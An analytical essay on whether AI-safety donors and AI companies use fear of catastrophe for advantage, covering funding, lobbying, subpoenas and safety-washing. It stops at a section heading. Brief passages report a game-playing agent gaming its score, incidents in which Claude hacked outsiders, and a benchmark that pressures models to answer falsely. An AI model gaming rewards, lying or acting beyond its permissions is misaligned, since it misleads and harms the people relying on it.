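Many people warned about AI before any of these donors could have paid them. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might pursue the purpose we gave it instead of the one we really wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about the danger from superintelligent machines by the early 2000s, about a decade before effective altruism had a name. Moskovitz's foundation first gave money to Yudkowsky's institute in 2016. That year the foundation also gave $5.6 million to a new centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had publicly warned about superintelligence in 2014.

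Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His warnings did not depend on a grant. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, also began to warn of catastrophe in 2023, but he later founded a nonprofit laboratory with money from several safety donors, including the Future of Life Institute. Those donors can't have paid for his earlier warnings, but readers should know about the funding when he speaks now.

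People who work for AI companies can also have ties to the movement. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Nanda's employer has little reason to want employees to say this. But Nanda has mentored young researchers in a training programme that Coefficient funds, so Nanda is not completely independent of the movement.

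A more careful version of the accusation, that donors choose who gets heard, could still be true. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI researchers think the risk is grave, and a foundation pays 50 of them to study and discuss it full time. The public will hear from worried researchers far more often than their share of the field would suggest, even though nobody has changed their mind. Surveys of the whole field are therefore a better guide to what experts think than a count of the experts on television. AI companies also influence who gets heard, since they pay many more researchers than the nonprofits do and rarely hire anyone to argue against building their products.

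Many of the movement's allies also have their own members and money. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation alongside the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The teachers' union signed the declaration, which demands more accountability from AI companies, even though it had accepted a share in a $23 million training programme paid for by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". Not all of these allies share the institute's worst fears, so they are less likely to have been simply repeating its message.

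### What the funders say

Berger defends Coefficient by arguing that somebody has to pay for this work before governments are ready to regulate, and that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. About ten years ago, when AI seemed a strange subject to most people, the foundation became interested in it because it thought even a low probability of an enormous outcome deserved attention. Berger thinks philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but would not win a majority vote.

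This reasonably explains why the foundation paid for research. It is a weaker defence of campaigns to influence voters, because a donor who pays to turn a minority view into a majority one is doing roughly what Sacks alleged. Environmentalists and abolitionists also had rich patrons, and few people now think that discredits them. The better objection to Coefficient is that one foundation has a lot of influence over which arguments about AI get professional advocates.

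Coefficient Giving has also argued that AI safety gets too little money for the size of the risk, noting that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023. That was 26 to 43 times what Coefficient committed to its AI safety portfolio in 2025, but only 9 to 15 times what it expected to commit in 2026, so the comparison is getting weaker. Other donors fund AI safety as well. The comparison will persuade only people who already take the danger seriously, because if AI's risks are as small as Sacks believes, even the 2025 budget was too large.

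The donors also have a financial interest in AI, which accounts of "doomer billionaires" often omit. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. Smith reports an estimate that the Anthropic and OpenAI stock market listings could create $370 billion in new charitable assets, and Coefficient expects to advise some of the donors. People whose fortunes depend on AI companies have a reason to hope the public doesn't turn against the technology altogether. But they might also gain from rules that hurt those companies' rivals, so any full disclosure should include their investments.

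Outsiders know a good deal about these funders because the funders disclose it. Coefficient lists most of its grants online, and Weiss-Blatt built the early totals from public data. Nobody could compile a similar list of Build American AI's donors. The Bull Moose Project calls the Future of Life Institute and another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, parts of a network of "front groups", but the term doesn't usually describe groups that, like these two, have publicly named their largest funders. The safety side discloses less when it works through political nonprofits such as Public First Action.

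### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to find out who was paying its critics. Elon Musk, who helped found the company and now runs a competitor, had sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional business. As part of its defence, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits, by NBC News' count. The nonprofits included the Future of Life Institute, Encode and The Midas Project, all of which had criticised the company.

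Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that several groups had begun opposing the restructuring around the same time. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing them. The suspicion had some basis, since Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Secretly paying charities to attack a rival would have been the same kind of front-group campaign that Byoir ran for the railroads.

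Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy had delivered the subpoena to his home, and that Musk had not funded the group. The subpoena demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, the state's AI safety bill, which Encode supported and the legislature was then considering. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said that OpenAI had asked for the names of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Calvin and Johnston saw these demands as intimidation. Kwon replied that broad requests are normal in litigation and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

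OpenAI's stated reason is a good explanation for the demands for funding records but a poor one for the demand for messages about SB 53, since Musk's lawsuit was about the company's structure, not state safety rules. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the episode did not look good, despite the possible risk to his career. Johnston later said The Midas Project had been unable to buy insurance against lawsuits over its publications, and that the subpoena might be the reason.

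## Company statements against lobbying records: is fear used to win protective rules?

Several AI companies warn that their own products might cause a catastrophe, and critics accuse them, like donors to the safety movement, of spreading fear for a purpose. Critics suggest that frightened legislators might pass rules that only the biggest companies can afford to follow, which economists call raising rivals' costs. They also suggest that investors might conclude that a technology capable of ending the world must be worth a lot of money. In Europe, critics say that talk of extinction distracts politicians from harms the companies are already causing.

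These explanations predict different behavior. A company that wants protective rules should support binding laws when legislators propose them, while one that only wants a distraction should oppose them.

### From licensing to "fear-mongering"

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He proposed safety tests, independent audits and a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke licences (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). IBM's witness did not want a new agency. Senator Josh Hawley objected that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and suggested letting injured people sue the companies instead.

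Altman also said that licensing should not slow down small companies, researchers or open-source projects, which release models for anyone to download and modify. He suggested requiring licenses only above a certain amount of computing power or, preferably, only for models with dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. That version would have spared most startups, but it could still have helped OpenAI if the agency had been slow to license a competitor about to cross the threshold.

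Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as signatories, but none of Meta's leaders. Many other signatories were academics with no AI product to sell. The statement didn't ask for any particular law, so it committed the executives who signed it to very little.

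That autumn, Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had taught Altman, said that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source, Business Insider reported. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to Futurism. Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that his own departure from Google "does not fit this conspiracy theory" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). That is a good defence of Hinton, but it doesn't address Ng's accusation against the companies.

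The accusers had interests too. Meta was giving its models away and had a lot to lose from limits on open source, and Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies. In a later letter, *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), Ng wrote that companies had pushed governments to burden their competitors and that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers to attract investors. Ng's *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026) compares this to oil companies' efforts to make people afraid of nuclear power. But the oil companies were frightening people about a competitor's product, as Edison's side did with alternating current, while some AI companies have warned that their own products might kill everyone.

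In October 2025, David Sacks of the White House accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He was responding to a speech by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, published in *Import AI 431* (2025), that compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the frightening shapes are real creatures. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

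In his speech, Clark connects public feeling to regulation. He says that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that people worried about AI should explain why to far more of the public. But the rules he asks for would apply to companies like Anthropic. He wants the public to force these companies to share data on jobs and mental health, and to publish details of AI systems that don't do what their makers intended.

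Sacks renewed the attack in August 2026. On a podcast Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Sacks predicted that China would race ahead while AI models waited for approval, as Americans queue for driving licences at the DMV.

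### The European version

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes nearly the opposite accusation in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions. The article contrasts AI companies, which talk about a future harm, with tobacco companies, which asked for more research into a present one. In 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. According to Kayser-Bril, warnings about the end of civilisation made those problems look small and suggested that only the companies could control their creations.

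The evidence is mostly about timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. By September 2023, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the extinction statement and praising the voluntary rules companies had adopted in the United States. But ChatGPT also came out between 2021 and 2023, which gave politicians another reason to think about more powerful AI. Kayser-Bril also points out that executives such as Elon Musk called for a pause in a March 2023 letter and then didn't pause. That is a fair criticism of Musk, who founded an AI company that year, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had not signed the letter.

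If the companies hoped that warnings about extinction would push present harms out of the AI Act, they failed. The final law kept its rules on uses such as hiring and credit. It also added duties for general-purpose models, the kind these companies sell, with extra duties for the most powerful ones.

OpenAI's lobbying supports Kayser-Bril's argument better than the timing does. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials the previous year that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, a classification that would have brought strict obligations. By then, Altman was touring the world asking for regulation. In May he had said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the act, though he soon took that back. OpenAI was trying to avoid regulation by seeking weaker rules in private than it called for in public, which is hard to reconcile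 with Ng's accusation that the big companies wanted strict rules.

### What the companies did about actual bills

In September 2023, the Senate majority leader asked a room of technology executives whether the government needed to regulate AI, and all of them raised their hands, according to Fortune (2023). The following year, California's SB 1047 tested that support. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

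OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the bill, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his own company. Both sides published polls that seemed to show the public agreed with them. The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

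SB 53, the milder law on safety plans, passed in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, and OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it". The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had urged the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium on state laws. Anthropic opposed the moratorium. OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 to shield companies from state rules if they cooperated with the federal government.

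| Company | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | State-law moratorium (2025) | Federal rules (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed the code of practice | Ambivalent, after winning amendments | Supported | Opposed | Wants an agency that can block releases |
| OpenAI | Lobbied for lighter rules; signed the code | Opposed | Could "live with it" once passed | Wanted protection from state laws | Wants federal testing; backed the Senate talks |
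| Google | Signed the code | Opposed | No public support | Reportedly lobbied for it | Wants an industry-funded body, with voluntary reviews at first |
| Meta | Refused to sign the code | Opposed | No public support | Reportedly lobbied for it | Opposes review before release |

The code in the second column is a voluntary guide to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, published in 2025.

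Altman's position changed considerably. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025, two years after asking the Senate to require licences, he returned to warn against letting regulation slow America down. When Senator Ted Cruz asked about requiring approval before release, Altman called the idea "disastrous". By July 2026 he was proposing a US-led international body to certify companies and countries. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all now wanted outside testing of the most advanced models before release.

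They still disagreed about who should make the final decisions. In September, OpenAI was the company most supportive of the Senate Commerce Committee's negotiations, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Anthropic was sceptical, as were Democrats and safety groups, who feared the result would let the industry regulate itself.

### Who would have been exempt

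Musk replied to Ng in 2023 that computer clusters costing billions of dollars were the risk, "not some startup in a garage". Most of the bills since then have drawn roughly the same distinction. SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and some lighter ones on smaller companies that train very large models. The EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models depend on how much computing went into training. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, scales its requirements to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

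The moratorium would have removed state rules for everyone, so it needed no exemption. It would have helped startups, but also freed the largest companies from the laws written specifically for them.

This counts against the charge as Sacks puts it, because a large company that cared only about profit should oppose a law that exempts startups. OpenAI, Google and Meta did oppose SB 1047. Anthropic supported SB 53 when its revenue was running at about $7 billion a year, far above the threshold. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) adds that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption and that tens of thousands of startups are its customers.

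Anthropic gave up little by supporting SB 53, however. It was already publishing a safety plan, and the law's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about 75 minutes of the company's revenue at the time. Anthropic may also have backed a mild law to head off a harsher one, since SB 1047 had reached the governor's desk. But that motive doesn't by itself explain why OpenAI, Google and Meta, which faced the same risk, did not publicly support SB 53.

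Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium is better evidence of sincerity, because it put the company at odds with the White House and most of its industry when it could have stayed quiet.

### The replies

The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, argued in 2024 against the theory that big technology companies spread fear of extinction to win protective rules. If that fear served them, he reasoned, their leaders should have been spreading it. Instead, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly tried to persuade Elon Musk to tone down his warnings as early as 2014. Lovely concluded that most of the industry didn't want regulation, despite what it told the Senate, and cited the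 campaign against SB 1047.

Lovely's survey shows that not all of big technology is behind the warnings. It is less informative about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose interests may differ from Nvidia's. A chip maker wants as many customers as possible, while a company with one of the three best models might welcome fewer competitors.

The warnings are also older than the companies. Shane Legg wrote about the danger of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before co-founding DeepMind. In February 2015, about ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2016, when Clark and Amodei both worked at OpenAI and Anthropic was still five years from being founded, they wrote about an AI system they had trained to play a boat-racing game. It learned to drive the boat in circles,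 repeatedly setting it on fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race.

People can use a belief they held early on to raise money later. In a May 2015 email disclosed in Musk's lawsuit, Altman told Musk that nobody could stop the development of AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. He promised that the new project would "aggressively support all regulation". Musk became one of OpenAI's main early donors. The email suggests that Altman expected to support regulation before he had a product to protect, and that fear helped fund the company. By late 2023, when OpenAI could raise money on its revenue, Altman was saying he didn't think humanity would go extinct. His views may have changed as he learned more about the technology, but the shift is also consistent with his emphasizing the danger when it helped him raise money and playing it down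 once he no longer needed it.

In August 2026, Amodei replied to Baker and Sacks on X that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains. He wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. As examples, he cited the revenue thresholds, tougher tests for the most advanced models, and the July petition on pacing AI development. He would apply the pacing only to the best models while others caught up. He called Anthropic "ambivalent" about SB 1047 and said it had objected that the bill's threshold was too low, which means Anthropic wanted the bill to cover fewer companies.

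Kahn answered Sacks by comparing AI regulation to restaurant regulation. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to joke that a sandwich shop there has to follow more rules than OpenAI. Kahn concedes that chains find it easier to comply with food safety laws than family businesses do, but he thinks the public is better off with the laws. The comparison does not settle how strict AI rules should be.

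### What would still fit the charge

Exempting small companies doesn't help every rival. Anthropic's most threatening competitors are large, and some of them publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. A developer can't recall such a model or monitor its users, so a rule that requires either burdens developers of open models, whatever their size, much more than it burdens Anthropic, whose models are closed.

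In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached the level of the best American systems. Later that month Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter limits on the chips and copying techniques that help Chinese companies build such models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). He did not call for a ban on open weights. These measures would clearly help Anthropic against a new competitor. However, Amodei had asked for strict chip controls long before Kimi K3, and Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. A sincere safety advocate and a profit-seeking company would also ask for nearly the same rule on open weights, so Amodei's motive can't be inferred from his request.

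In early 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, defended the company's decision to stop sharing its research openly. He predicted that open-sourcing AI would come to seem obviously unwise, but said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

Amodei presents slowing down the leading AI companies as a sacrifice, but it could also save them money. Suppose three leading companies each spend $20 billion a year on training new models, mainly to keep up with one another. If a rule halves that spending for all three, each saves $10 billion and none falls behind the other two. The 1971 ban on broadcast cigarette advertising helped tobacco companies in a similar way, because they no longer had to match one another's commercials. The saving would disappear if cheaper rivals caught up during the slowdown and took the leaders' customers, as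 Amodei expects. To judge whether a rule slowing the leaders was a sacrifice, one would need to know whether it also slowed those rivals.

Under Hassabis's proposal, the industry would fund the body that sets its standards, and reviews that start as voluntary could later become a condition of selling a model. Axios notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through such a process, while most startups don't. Federal oversight might prevent abuse, but this proposal is closer to what Hawley feared in 2023 than anything in SB 53.

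### A warning that could be checked

Unlike predictions of extinction, some of the companies' warnings can be tested now because they are about what a model can already do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that the company would not release it to the public. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Critics called this marketing. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the wider habit of issuing such warnings "doom trolling".

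The announcement made the product look powerful. It may also have helped Anthropic politically, since the blogger thezvi, in *AI #165*, partly credited Mythos for the company's better relations with the White House that spring. These effects don't show whether the model could do what Anthropic said.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw in a program from exploiting it, which means writing an attack that uses the flaw to break in. Mythos was a real advance at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was unclear whether Mythos was much more useful in practice for finding them.

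The review therefore supports the warning better than the promised benefit. Mythos was unusually good at producing the working exploits that attackers need, but it was uncertain how much it improved on finding flaws, which defenders mostly need to do before anyone else does. Its seven-month lead was also modest. If the trend had continued without Mythos, some model would have reached the same level by about November 2026. It would be wrong to conclude from the announcement that only Anthropic could build such a model, or from the critics that nothing had changed.

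The events that followed are hard to reconcile with a plan to win protective rules. On 9 June Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some risky requests to a weaker system. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw both models, which stayed offline until July. Fear of AI hacking had led to a restriction, and Anthropic was the first company it hurt. The government then also delayed the wide release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In August OpenAI reported that its unreleased model Astra posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk under the company's own rules.

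Epoch isn't perfectly neutral. It takes money from Coefficient Giving, whose main donor has interests in both Anthropic and AI safety and might welcome a finding that Mythos was impressive and dangerous. But Epoch endorsed only half of Anthropic's case, and it used public evidence that the critics can check.

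## Safety-washing: safety claims compared with conduct

Critics call it safety-washing when a company does much less about the dangers of its product than it advertises, even if it is right about how dangerous the product is. They use the word for at least three different things, and evidence of one is often not evidence of the others.

### From hotel towels to red lines

The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in a 1986 essay about hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels to help the environment. The request saved the hotels money on laundry, and Westerveld had seen it at a resort in Fiji that was expanding at the time.

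The term "ethics washing" caught on around 2018, when technology companies were publishing AI principles and appointing ethics boards. Google announced an outside ethics council in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, after employees objected to one of the members. The following week, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused industry of ethics washing in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, writing that it cultivates ethical debates to delay real regulation. Metzinger belonged to a 52-member group that wrote AI ethics guidelines for the European Commission, and had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The final guidelines dropped the phrase. About five years later, the EU's AI Act of 2024 banned one of the proposed red lines, the scoring of citizens by their behaviour.

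In 2022 Adam Scholl applied the idea to AI safety in a post on the forum LessWrong. Scholl drew a comparison with the oil company Chevron, which keeps a small butterfly preserve in California and spent far more advertising the preserve than maintaining it.

Safety-washing takes three forms. In the plainest, a company announces a pledge and then does little about it. In the second, which Metzinger criticized, companies offer voluntary promises in place of a law. A company might keep every one of those promises and still be safety-washing, because their purpose was to avoid stricter rules. In the third, researchers make a model more capable and call the result safety progress.

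### When a safety score measures capability

Relabelling is the easiest of these to measure. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of models' results on safety benchmarks with their general ability. To score each model's capability, they put its results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics on a common scale and calculated the weighted average that best captured the differences between models. This average accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

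On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the correlation with general capability was about 0.8. A developer could therefore have trained a bigger model, done no work on honesty, and advertised the higher score as a safety improvement. On MACHIAVELLI, which counts harmful acts in text adventure games, the correlation was about −0.5, so more capable models tended to behave worse. Two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy gave very different results. The Brier score had a correlation of about 0.95, largely because it also rewards correct answers. The other measure, which covers only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of about 0.2.

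Suppose a company's old model scored 60 on a safety test and its new one scores 70. If the trend across all models predicts a score of 69 for a model as capable as the new one, the company's safety team deserves credit for at most one of those ten points.

The other nine points still benefit users if better models do repeat fewer myths, regardless of who gets the credit. A high correlation can also mislead. If the richest companies build the most capable models and also do the most safety training, the two scores will rise together even though the safety training is effective. The method is therefore better at identifying scores that need closer examination than at showing that anyone is safety-washing.

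The correlations are out of date because they describe models that companies replaced long ago. The method is still more useful, partly as a guide to designing tests. In 2025 Ren and others published MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy by asking a model a neutral question and then pressuring it to answer falsely. Larger models scored higher for accuracy but not for honesty.

### Auditing the promises

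*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared what companies had promised with evidence that they had done it. Sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the Biden administration, beginning in 2023. The study broke these into specific items and gave credit only for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

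A zero here means that the company had published no evidence that it protects its model weights. Some companies may still have good security and sensible reasons not to describe it. But they made the promise to the public, and it gives the public no reason to trust them more if outsiders can't tell whether they kept it.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on what they do, whether or not they promised to do it. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control superhuman AI. The institute campaigns against building such systems, so its choice of indicators probably makes the grades harsher, but it has less obvious reason to favour one developer over another.

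California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, so breaking those plans can now be illegal. In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company had rated a high cybersecurity risk. According to the group, OpenAI's plan required extra safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its developers' wishes, and OpenAI released it without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. The plan's wording makes both the accusation and the defence understandable, which is a reason to write such plans more carefully.

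The same law gives companies a reason to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists criticisms from Nathan Calvin of Encode, who complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Calvin says the framework contains nothing binding about how the company uses its models internally.

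Some promises are specific enough to check without a scoring system. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to work out how to control superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported the following May that the team had never received anything close to that and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had just dissolved the team after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The four years weren't up, and OpenAI said the work would continue elsewhere in the company. Still, this is one of the clearest public cases of publicity without action, because OpenAI promised a precise amount and the people who were supposed to get it said they didn't.

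### The promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks first published in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models advance faster than the protections. The promise applied even if nobody else paused.

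On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the reasons were "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member defended more flexible responses over binding the company in advance. In place of the pause, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of some of those reports. It also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead of its rivals and that the risk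 of catastrophe is significant.

People disagree about whether this broke a promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did, and that some now consider every laboratory's safety commitments worthless. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The 2024 version already allowed it to lower its standards if a reckless competitor got there first, so in 2026 the company was making an existing exception its general policy.

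In an article on the AI Now Institute's site, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, calls Anthropic's earlier policy a "veneer of safety". Khlaaf argues that the company had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to ordinary errors and misuse, such as fraud. This criticism of Anthropic's priorities would apply even if the company had kept the pause.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the policy's dates with the company's valuations. Anthropic was worth $4 billion when it made the commitment and $380 billion when it dropped it. The timing is suggestive, but Anthropic also kept the commitment while its value rose to $183 billion, about 46 times the original figure. Nearly every leading AI company's value rose sharply in those years, so almost anything Anthropic did in 2026 would have coincided with a record valuation.

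Whatever Anthropic intended in 2023, its scaling policy is a poor example of a promise offered in place of law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also said it used "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, even as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

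The signers rarely agree about AI. They include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long made light of extinction fears; and Nate Soares, who thinks extinction likely. Three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics also signed, as did Metzinger, seven years after his complaint about ethics washing. There were more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

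The phrase "self-serving regulation" partly explains such a broad alliance. Verdon's side can take it to mean that Anthropic wants rules that burden its competitors. But *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, accused the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills. People who hold either of these opposing complaints could sign the same sentence.

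The word "quietly" is hard to defend, at least for the largest change, version 3.0, which Anthropic announced on its website and explained to reporters. The *Wall Street Journal* covered it under a headline about the company dialling back its commitments.

The statement deserves the same scrutiny as any other campaign. The Center for AI Safety said in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined a rare coalition" in signing. Six days later, it said in its newsletter that it had led the statement. Nobody concealed the connection, since the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the Center and Constantin named it as the organiser the next day. But "joined" is a strange word for the organiser to use, and safety groups would have noticed if a company had used it, as they did with OpenAI's child-safety coalition.

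Some signers also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, an Anthropic competitor, and now runs another AI company. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center and was the senior researcher on *Safetywashing*, has advised xAI. Geoffrey Irving, by contrast, had something to lose by signing, because he is chief scientist of Resolution, whose largest known funder distributes an early Anthropic investor's money. His signature is therefore better evidence of a sincere opinion. Few of the mathematicians can know much about Anthropic's internal conduct, and their fame adds little to the argument.

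Soares argues for a more demanding standard in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). Leaders of AI companies say they can't stop the race, so they should at least run it more safely than others would. Soares isn't sure whether that is moral, but argues that anyone who joins the race for this reason must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to race. A company could keep all its promises and still fail to meet this standard.

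Dario Amodei had already answered most of these charges in October, in a long reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces. Amodei defended the "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a leading company can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for the rest. He said Anthropic competes so hard because this works much better from a leading position. He also said the changes to the scaling policy gave the company flexibility it needed, but conceded that it could have handled some other matters better, including a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden a good deal of state law.

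The "race to the top" can be used to excuse nearly anything that keeps Anthropic in front. Amodei seems to recognise this weakness, because the reply also lists decisions that cost the company money, such as delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies and installing strict filters against biological weapons. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive but suspects that other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

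### Examiners in the building

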